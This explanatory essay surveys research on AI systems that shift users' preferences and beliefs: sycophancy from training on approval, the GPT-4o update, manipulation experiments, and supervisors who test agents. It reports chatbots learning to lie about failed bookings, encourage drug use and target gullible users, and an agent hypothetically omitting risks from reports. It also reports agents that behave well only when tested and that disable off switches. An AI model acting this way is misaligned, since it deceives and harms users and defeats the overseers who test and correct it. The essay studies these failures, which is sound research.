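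The rule can also be too permissive. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, and he rates his situation at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but he is worried and still disappointed, and rates his situation at −5. Frightening him is still the best policy under ParetoUD, because every version of Charlie, comparing amounts of water by his own standards, prefers two units to one. None of them judges the change from a calm Charlie to an anxious one. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, and acknowledge that their model can't directly represent people's preferences about how their own preferences change.

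### Corruption and growth with the same numbers

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge gives her energy, and once she is energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's case. Yet many people who object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, because they think the energetic Diana better represents who she wants to be. If they are right about both cases, no rule that uses only the mathematical structure can be right about both, since it must treat Bob and Diana alike. In the reporting example, informing the operator and steering her could look identical because the model omitted her mind. This model includes the person's mind, with a full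 set of judgments for each version of it, but corruption and growth can still look identical in it.

Carroll and colleagues accept that the problem would disappear if the description were complete, with rewards that reflected that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy. But they doubt that anyone could obtain such a description by asking people for ratings. A convinced conspiracy theorist doesn't mark down false theories for being false. The intuition about Diana is also disputable. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone, and a trainer that overrides her is being paternalistic.

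Philosophers have discussed similar cases without agreeing on an answer. Derek's story is adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He has since lost the desire, and he asks whether it still gives him a reason to write poems. If it does, an assistant can't dismiss a person's earlier wishes just because she has dropped them. If it doesn't, Alice's old instruction about unhealthy food gives her assistant no reason to follow it.

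Nora Ammann's work on "legitimate value change" concerns which changes in a person's values are acceptable. One approach is to judge a change by how it came about, as most definitions of manipulation do. Bob's conversion would look more acceptable if the assistant had given him sound evidence and he had weighed it for himself. A DR-MDP could record such details in its state, but someone would still have to decide which methods of influence are legitimate before an objective could take those details into account.

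Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive best policy for a person whose preferences change. They are cautiously optimistic because people regularly help friends and children through such changes in ways most of us find acceptable, without a theory of whether to serve a person's earlier or later preferences. An AI assistant might aim for the same standard.

### What counts as doing nothing

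Several of these objectives depend on an inaction policy, but some systems have no obvious one. A recommender, for example, always has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably do that, though they admit the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, the reader's disillusionment would count as his natural development, and showing him honest news would count as influence.

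The meaning of the baseline also changes once people rely on a system. Someone whose assistant has encouraged her every day for a year would notice if it suddenly went silent. The inaction policy could mean that the assistant goes silent now or that it never existed, and these imply different things about how she would have developed.

A clear baseline may still be a bad one. Without the assistant, Bob would still have friends, advertisers and other software trying to change his mind. If his friends were going to make him a conspiracy theorist, the constrained objective would require the assistant to let this happen, because talking him out of it would alter his natural development. Carroll and colleagues recognize that an assistant that avoids influencing people can't improve their lives beyond what would have happened anyway. They still think the baseline is useful for analysis, and that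 designers should be especially cautious where they can't define it.

### Preserving a person's options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI which does what people intend is not necessarily safe, because it can change what they intend. People's feeling of being in control is no safeguard either, since psychologists can manipulate it in experiments. An AI should therefore also protect people's agency, which the paper defines roughly as having valuable goals to choose from and being able to achieve them.

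They measure a person's agency at time t by adding up the value of the goals open to her,

F_t = Σ_i f(g_i,t)

where f counts both how much a goal would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. A large gain in one goal could then outweigh the complete loss of others. To prevent this, they multiply the value of any goal that an action makes worse by a penalty factor ζ. The AI chooses the action with the highest sum of expected human approval and penalized agency.

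The formula doesn't quite work as intended. Suppose a person has three goals with values of 4, 3 and 3, and an action would raise the first to 11 and eliminate the other two. Her agency would rise from 10 to 11. The penalty makes no difference because ζ multiplies the remaining value of each lost goal, which is zero. A penalty on the value lost would work better.

Mitelut and colleagues also simulate how options might disappear. A person chooses 10,000 times between four actions that are equally rewarding on average. When only random events affect how she values the actions, she keeps choosing all four. The researchers then add a truthful AI that knows exactly what she values. It recommends whichever action it expects her to value most and slightly raises that action's value to her. Each nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random changes, but she gradually favours one action and neglects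 the rest.

Small nudges matter because they keep pushing in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random steps of 1 up or down, the total is typically about 100 from the start, while a steady nudge of 0.005 per step adds up to 50. The result depends on assuming that recommending an action makes a person value it more and that nothing, such as boredom, pulls her back. It shows how a feedback loop could narrow someone's choices, but not how often this happens to real people.

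An AI that kept using the person's initial values narrowed her choices less, but it still narrowed them. A hard limit on how far the AI could change the value of an action preserved her choices better, a result the researchers call trivial. Such a limit doesn't require anyone to decide which version of the person is right. But someone has to set it, and it would restrict the personal trainer as much as the conspiracy recommender.

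Measuring agency could in principle distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, if believing in conspiracy theories closes off worthwhile goals and exercise opens them up. But this requires a judgment about which goals are worthwhile. Mitelut and colleagues count only goals that promote well-being, and suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a working standard. They also argue that AI systems must increasingly make these judgments, because people often fail to notice when they are losing control. That would give an assistant authority over the choices that its definition of agency is supposed to protect.

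Alice's instruction to refuse her future requests is a hard case for this approach, because she exercised her agency in giving an instruction that removes one of her options. If the assistant's measure of agency treats burgers as a worthwhile goal, the assistant has a reason to ignore her when she asks for help resisting them. If it doesn't, removing burgers doesn't reduce her agency by that measure, and the agency term gives the assistant no reason to comply when she later changes her mind.

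## Chatbots trained on user approval

Companies already train chatbots partly on signs that users are satisfied. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. Engineers first train a base model on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, several reward signals score the answers, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it, among other things. OpenAI says the choice and weighting of these signals shape how the model behaves.

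The human judgments for this kind of training usually come from paid raters, but they can also come from users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, explain that user feedback appeals to companies because it is free, tracks the satisfaction and engagement they want to increase, and allows a model to adapt to individuals. But it also gives a model more to exploit. A model normally knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users have often just told the model about themselves and their problems, so it can also learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users.

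Developers can also replace the person with a second language model that plays the user. The simulated user is then literally part of the environment, a program that takes in the agent's message and returns a reply.

### Simulated customers

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, use a simulated user to test customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The state of the test has two parts. The database, s_db, holds the company's orders or reservations. The user state, s_user, consists of a written instruction about who the user is and what she wants, together with the conversation so far. The agent can act on the database or send the user a message, and each has its own transition:

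(s_db, a_db) → (s′_db, o_db)

(s_user, a_user) → (s′_user, o_user)

Ordinary program code updates the database, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. The user's response, however, is random. The test adds the agent's message to the conversation and has a language model, originally GPT-4, write the reply, which becomes the agent's observation. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes this as a partially observable MDP, with the user's identity and preferences as a hidden part of the state.

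In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the agent can do only one of these, she prefers the one that saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. According to her instruction, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The agent never sees this instruction and has to find out what she wants by talking to her.

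The reward is 1 if the final database matches the only correct one and the agent's messages contain the required information, and 0 otherwise. Mei's approval doesn't affect the reward. If the agent talked her into keeping the water bottle, the database would be wrong and the reward would be 0, even if she sounded pleased. Her goal is fixed before the conversation starts, like θ in an assistance game, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The agent could still mistreat her while producing the correct database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get a reward of 1 after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules.

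Later versions give the simulated user more to do. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer has trouble with her phone, and only she can operate it. The agent can look up her account, but it has to ask her to turn off airplane mode. Barres and colleagues describe this as a decentralized partially observable MDP, in which two players each see part of the world and act towards a shared reward. Agents' success rates were around 20% lower when they had to guide a user than when they controlled all the tools themselves.

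This user is formally a second player, but it is a language model that isn't learning, so its policy is fixed. Its designers also limited its planning so that it mainly carries out the agent's requests. The reduction from two players to one therefore applies exactly.

The simulated users also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues report error rates of 16% (6% critical) for their phone customers and 40% (12% critical) for the original shop customers. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) controls a bank's simulated customers more tightly by scripting parts of their behaviour, while a language model generates the rest. For example, if the agent freezes all three of a customer's debit cards, a rule makes her reveal that she has found one in a jacket pocket. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives the customers voices, with different accents and background noise.

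Developers also train agents with simulated users. The subtitle of *MIMESIS* (2026) calls learned user simulators "training environments for interactive agents". According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), simulated users range from cooperative customers to vague or emotional ones with lasting personalities, and the rewards have become more elaborate along with them. One framework in the survey trains agents on persuasion, among other tasks. An agent has little to gain from making a simulated user feel or believe something when its reward depends only on a database. But if the reward depends on what the simulated user feels, the agent is in the same position as the reporting agent, whose reward was the operator's approval.

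### Training on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues built this kind of training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and let it talk to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the answers. They then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving. Each conversation lasted only one or two steps.

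They chose four situations where they expected trouble:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist that she wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for her wish | Encourage her, sometimes with advice on how to do it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the error | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or discourage her from travelling |
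| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the harms, so that she is more likely to try it |
| A user asks about politics in a way that reveals her opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The training method has no planning component. It samples answers at random and reinforces those with good ratings, so small differences between harmless answers were enough to start the process. The researchers found the same tendency in the Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

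The smoking case resembles the example of the reporting agent, because the chatbot also learned to leave out a risk. However, Williams and colleagues consider the set-up unrealistic, since their simulated users have a good experience whenever they take the harmful action.

Some users in therapy would not reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users could be influenced by harmful means to give good ratings, while the others gave good ratings only to appropriate answers. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice.

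A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that gameable users approve only of encouragement, that other users approve only of good advice, and that each approval is worth 1:

| Chatbot's policy | Average reward when 2% of users are gameable |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 |
| Give everyone good advice | 0.98 |
| Encourage gameable users and give the rest good advice | 1.00 |

Treating the groups differently gains only 0.02 on average, but it loses nothing with the other 98% of users as long as the chatbot can tell them apart. The chatbot could do this in the experiment because the background descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on it. The result also held when the descriptions didn't imply this and the groups differed in some other way.

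The researchers chose the 2% figure, so it isn't an estimate of how many real people are gameable. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so even 2% of users would be at least 14 million people.

### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing this. One was to mix existing safety data into each round of training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour towards therapy users, even when safety data made up 75% of the total.

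The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to check the conversations and remove harmful ones before the chatbot could learn from them. They tried a simple question about harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point scale, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't reliably improve the results further.

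In the booking case, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This let it avoid reporting the error and was harder for the filter to detect. The filter was better at detecting harm in the therapy and political conversations, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that the filter had let through.

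Neither safeguard changed the reward. Users still gave better ratings when the chatbot hid the error, so once the filter caught one way of hiding it, training reinforced another. The approaches in earlier sections would change the objective, for example by scoring answers as a user would have judged them without the chatbot's influence. Williams and colleagues doubt that any existing proposal of this kind works without unrealistic assumptions.

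Standard tests did not reliably reveal the problem either. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original model on tests of toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users or agree with them). When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all. A test with ordinary users will miss behaviour that appears only with a few unusual ones. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores without solving the problem, which could give developers false confidence.

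The researchers also asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write down its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often proposed to deceive or manipulate the user for their own benefit. If this reasoning reflects how the chatbot chose its answers, it is evidence of intent as well as incentive. But a model's written reasoning can differ from the process that produces its answer, and training may simply have taught the chatbot to justify whatever earned good ratings.

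### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the evening of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

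The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial by itself, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A weighted reward can produce this pattern. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. If users' approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total rewards are

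candid: 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.5 + 0.3w

and flattery wins when w is above 0.6. If w starts at 0.5, a change that raises it by 0.08 makes no difference to which answer wins, but two such changes raise it to 0.66 and reverse the result. Real training involves many more signals and changes behaviour more gradually, but a series of individually harmless adjustments can still have a harmful total effect.

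OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to go ahead, which it now calls the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check on this problem because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers, and patterns of use. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training. The expert testers were judging something else, so their doubts were more informative than one would expect from so few people.

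*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A click records what someone thinks of an answer when she reads it, but not whether she later regrets an impulsive decision that the answer encouraged.

The case supports the warning from Williams and colleagues with evidence from a product with real users, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and describes its explanation as an early assessment. It doesn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI also doesn't suggest that GPT-4o picked out vulnerable people, as the chatbots trained on simulated users did.

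### How far real people change their minds

The ability to persuade people, an incentive to do so and a tendency to try are different things. The training experiments and the GPT-4o update concern an incentive and the behaviour that training on it produced. Most experiments with real participants measure ability instead. Researchers tell the model what to argue for, so the results don't show whether it would have tried to influence anyone without being told to.

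In the Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model with the covert goal was Gemini 3 Pro. Participants rated their view of a policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read cards that argued for one side. Everyone then rated their view again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or by giving up part of a bonus payment to donate, invest or try the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

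In one version of the experiment, the model was also told to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, it was told not to deceive people or invent information.

Talking to the model changed minds more often than reading the cards did, but not in every domain:

- On investments, both versions of the model were more effective than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to stake their bonus.
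- On public policy, both versions were more effective at changing views and getting people to support a petition, but not at getting them to donate.
- On health, the version with manipulative tactics reversed more people's views than the cards did. The version without them was less effective than the cards at strengthening views people already held.

The comparison is with one-sided cards, so it measures what a conversation adds to written arguments, not how much people would change compared with hearing no arguments. The weak results on health may be partly due to unusually persuasive cards, which took the form of reviews from other people. The model's safeguards may also have contributed, since participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health.

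Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. A designer who estimated a transition function from British participants could therefore be wrong about Indian ones, even with the same model and nearly the same task.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's messages contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The lower figure comes closer to measuring the model's tendency to manipulate, because nobody had asked it to. But the model still had a covert goal, which an ordinary chatbot usually doesn't, so 8.8% is not an estimate of how often people encounter manipulation in everyday use. OpenAI's account concerns everyday use but gives no figures for how often GPT-4o flattered people or how much this affected them.

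Participants were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in conversations where it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

Other research suggests that much of the persuasion comes from information. Akbulut and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that the amount of factual content in a model's messages mattered more than the model's size or how well it tailored the messages to the individual. They also cite experiments in which models were more persuasive than people paid according to how well they persuaded. Rational persuasion relies on facts, but a model can still choose which ones to mention, as the reporting agent did.

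### Predicting a change of mind

An agent that treats a person as part of its environment needs to predict how that person's beliefs will respond to its actions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested how well language models can do this. 1,035 people in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or beneficial. Some versions also used a profile of the participant. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

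The average change, ignoring its direction, was about 16 points. But the median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points, so the average is a poor predictor of how a particular person would respond.

The researchers first tried existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging how persuasive a conversation is. Almost none of the scores were related to how far people's beliefs moved. The best was a general rating of persuasiveness, with a correlation of only 0.137. These methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, but that language did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed.

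They then gave four language models each conversation and the participant's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. GPT-4o did best, with a typical error (root mean square) of 20 points. Predicting the average change for everyone would have produced an error of about 22 points, the standard deviation of the changes. The models could partly predict how people would respond, but not accurately enough to be confident about any one person.

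Adding people's demographic details and personality scores didn't consistently improve the models' predictions. The models also made different systematic errors, with GPT-4o slightly underestimating how far people would move towards the statement and Llama-3.1-70B overestimating it. If a designer simulated a person with one of these models, the choice of model would affect how easily the simulated person changed her mind.

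A company may be unable to predict how an answer will affect a particular user and still train a model that influences its users effectively on average. The chatbots in the training experiments didn't need to predict reactions explicitly, because they learned from thousands of ratings which kinds of answer worked. Poor prediction would still make it harder for a manipulative system to plan a conversation around one person's likely reactions.

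These experiments measure beliefs only immediately after a conversation, so they don't show how those beliefs change later. A person who moves 16 points on the rating scale may move back the next day, or may repeat what she has learned to other people and become more certain of it.

### What simulated users leave out

Simulated users may respond quite differently from real people, who are hard to predict. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study using τ-bench, calls them "unreliable proxies for human users" in its subtitle. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares how real and simulated users behave on 165 of the same customer-service tasks and how they judge the agent afterwards. These judgments matter particularly for training on approval, because a simulator that talks like a person might still approve of different things.

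Akbulut and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they replaced their human participants with simulated ones. The persuading model used manipulative tactics more often with the simulated participants. They think this was probably because the simulated participants behaved differently in conversation. A test with simulated users can therefore mismeasure a model's tendency to manipulate as well as people's susceptibility to manipulation.

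Shi and colleagues also point out that many simulated users inadvertently give away what will happen later in the conversation. A simulator receives its full instructions at the start, while a real customer may not know what she wants until she hears the options.

The booking experiment shows that the incentive to lie can depend heavily on what a simulated user can discover. In the reporting example, omitting the risk stopped being advantageous once the operator discovered more than one omission in nine and became wary. The simulated travellers could not see that a booking had failed, and the conversation ended before they could find out. Their discovery rate was effectively zero, so lying brought no later penalty.

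A real traveller would eventually discover that she had no ticket, perhaps at the airport. That would reduce the chatbot's incentive to lie only if her later anger affected the training. If the company had already counted her thumbs-up and never connected it to the missing ticket, the chatbot would still have been rewarded for the lie. Williams and colleagues give this delay as one reason they think some real feedback resembles their simulation.

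The researchers did not test their chatbots on real users, because repeatedly releasing and retraining them would have been expensive and, in these situations, possibly unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism in a lower-stakes setting, but it does not show how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

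The simulations are therefore much better evidence about training than about people. They show that an ordinary training method can lead a chatbot to find and exploit a weakness in user feedback, even when few users have it. The researchers built this weakness into the simulated users, so only studies of real users can establish how common and how strong it is, and whether people learn to resist.

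*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* provides some evidence that people can resist manipulation when they know it is happening. In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the interface labelled manipulative messages during the conversation, explained the tactics and showed what the chatbot's aim might be. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than the beliefs of people without this help. They also considered its advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and reliable.

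All the participants spoke to a manipulative chatbot, so the comparison doesn't show whether the labels helped people recognise bad advice or made them distrust advice in general. People might also ignore an honest chatbot that was wrongly labelled. In either case, a model of how people respond that was fitted only to the group without labels would have greatly overestimated the chatbot's influence on the group that saw them.

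## The operator who studies the agent

In most of the models so far, the person responds to what the agent has done or said. But an operator who examines an agent before using it can also respond to what it would do. Suppose the operator who reads the weekly reports now tests every agent before giving it the job, by reading its code or running it on old projects, and uses only those that always report plainly. She still approves half of all plain reports, so an agent that always reports plainly earns 0.5 per report. An agent that would omit the risk never gets the job, so it earns 0.

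Once an agent has the job, however, the operator still approves 80% of the reports that omit a risk. An agent that takes its job for granted and picks the best action each week will therefore omit the risk and earn 0.8 instead of 0.5. If the operator's test is accurate, she foresees this and rejects the agent, which then earns nothing. An agent that would report the risk every week, even though this earns less once it has the job, is hired and earns 0.5.

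The reduction from two players to one relied on a fixed probability π_H(h | s, a) that the operator does h after report a in state s. When the operator studies the agent, that probability also depends on the agent's whole policy π, so it becomes π_H(h | s, a, π), but the transition function T′(s′ | s, a) doesn't take π as an input. Adding "the agent has passed" to the state doesn't help, because it records the result of the test but not that the result depended on how the agent would behave afterwards.

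The best policy may now involve chance, which is another sign that the problem has stopped being an MDP. A finite MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomize. But suppose the test is a single trial report, which the agent can't tell from a real one, and the operator notices an omission in it only half the time. An agent that omits the risk with probability p then passes with probability 1 − p/2 and expects to earn

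(1 − p/2) × (0.5 + 0.3p)

a report. Always reporting plainly gives 0.5 and always omitting the risk gives 0.4. Omitting it one time in six gives about 0.504, which is the maximum. If the agent can recognize the trial, it can report plainly there and omit the risk in every real report, for 0.8. The trial is then just one more state in an ordinary MDP, and it tells the operator nothing about the real reports.

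Newcomb's problem in philosophy has this structure. A reliable predictor studies how someone makes decisions and fills two boxes with money accordingly, before she chooses which to take. *Pitfalls of the agent model* (Flint, 2021) defines such cases as those in which part of the environment depends on an examination of how someone decides, through a channel other than her actions.

### When a supervisor overrides the agent

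Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give the policy a place in the model. Their modified-action MDP adds one function to an ordinary MDP:

P_A(a | π, s)

When an agent follows policy π and nothing interferes, the probability that action a actually happens in state s is π(a | s). The probability can differ from this if a motor is faulty, a filter blocks dangerous actions, or a supervisor inspects the agent's neural network and lets it continue only if she is satisfied.

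Their main experiment has a supervisor much like the operator. An agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit in both places:

| | Completing the task | Exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, she aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, and each algorithm arrived at the same policy every time. The expected rewards here follow from the pay-offs and the 10% chance of getting the other setting:

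| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and completed the task in both places would expect 1.8.

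The algorithms differ in what they learn from an override. Q-learning updates its estimate for whichever action actually happened. When the supervisor aborts the task, it learns that aborting is bad but nothing about exploiting, because the agent never got to exploit. It also values each state by the best action available there, so reality still looks attractive. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without any intervention, provided it keeps trying every action in every state.

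Sarsa values a state by the next action instead of the best one. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy selects, and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens, so it learns that entering reality leads to an aborted task, and it avoids reality. But it still ignores the override when choosing what to do in its current state.

Evolution strategies try out whole policies and keep variations of those that get the most reward. They therefore take into account every way a policy affects reward, including through the supervisor's test, and arrive at a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable, even though they get the least reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

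An agent that takes overrides into account can gain by steering towards situations where the supervisor is less able to intervene, for instance by hiding from her. It can also gain by having a policy that looks acceptable to her. But ignoring overrides has a drawback too. In two other small gridworlds, the algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank whisky that made many of their later moves random, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch.

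A designer can model both correctly by treating the interruption as an override and the whisky's effect as a change of state. This works because the whisky's effect depends only on what the policy would do in the current state. A response that depends on the whole policy, like the operator's, can't be modeled as a change of state.

The experiment used a world with three states and did not include the policy-gradient methods that developers commonly use to train chatbots. But it shows that predicting what an agent will learn about its supervisor requires knowing the learning algorithm as well as the reward and the supervisor's rule.

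### A world that contains AIXI

AIXI cannot learn about such an operator by itself, even though it weighs every program that could describe its surroundings. Each program receives only AIXI's actions as input, not its policy. A program may therefore describe an operator who happens to reject AIXI, but not one who rejects it because of what it would have done.

An operator who could predict AIXI perfectly would raise a further problem, because she would have to reproduce AIXI's choices, and no program can do that. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the environments it considers. Those environments therefore can't include one that contains a second AIXI. The proof that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth no longer applies, because it assumes that the true environment is among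 those AIXI considers, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons without considering that the game could be running her.

### Agents that predict themselves

The most direct fix is to have the candidate programs predict the agent's actions as well as its perceptions. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Each program describes a single sequence of alternating actions and perceptions and gains weight when it predicts either well, so the agent's own actions are evidence about which world it is in.

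Suppose the operator has tested an agent but has not yet told it the result. The agent considers two possibilities equally likely: either it reports plainly 90% of the time and has passed, or it reports plainly 10% of the time and has failed, in which case none of its reports will earn any reward. For joint AIXI, filing a plain report raises the probability that it has passed to 90%, and omitting the risk lowers it to 10%. For ordinary AIXI, the probability stays at 50% whatever it does.

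| | Expected reward for reporting plainly | Expected reward for omitting the risk |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Joint AIXI | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |

Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would most like to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory considers only an action's effects. The report can't change the result of a finished test, so causal decision theory recommends omitting the risk.

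Wyeth and Hutter's negative result concerns an environment that repeats the agent's last action, a 0 or a 1, back to it. A person would notice this rule at once, but Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on it. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and no computer program could generate the sequence it requires.

Joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter show that if joint AIXI rescales them to add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whoever chooses the actions. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, such as an operator who approves 80% of certain reports. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well when choosing its own actions,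 since it might never produce the sequences that cause the trouble.

In an older repair, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute enlarged the list of candidates by giving the programs access to a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about what programs with access to the same oracle will do. With this change, AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, and those environments can include other agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, but it still describes an agent with unlimited computation. They are less convinced by a model by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is only a collection of bits inside the universe's computation, because it assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

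In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine self-prediction with reflective oracles. Their agent has beliefs about "universes" that include the agent itself, everyone else, and how they all learn. They show that such agents have a grain of truth despite considering every computable universe. Several of these agents can therefore predict one another consistently, each accounting for the others' predictions of it.

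They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Suppose each copy scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other copy does, so it is the rational choice in classical game theory. But if an agent assigns probability r to the other copy making the same choice, its expected score is 3r for cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) for defecting. Cooperating is better when r is above 5/7.

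The agents don't need to see each other's code. They may be similar because developers built them from the same base model, or because they found the same solution to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple explanations gives more weight to universes with similar agents, because those universes take less space to describe.

If an operator tests an agent by running a copy of it, an evidential agent could treat its own plain report as a sign that the copy passed. This reasoning works only until the agent learns the result. Once joint AIXI knows that it has passed, only the first of its two candidates remains, and omitting the risk is worth 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the plain report. An operator with an accurate test would have foreseen the omission and rejected the agent.

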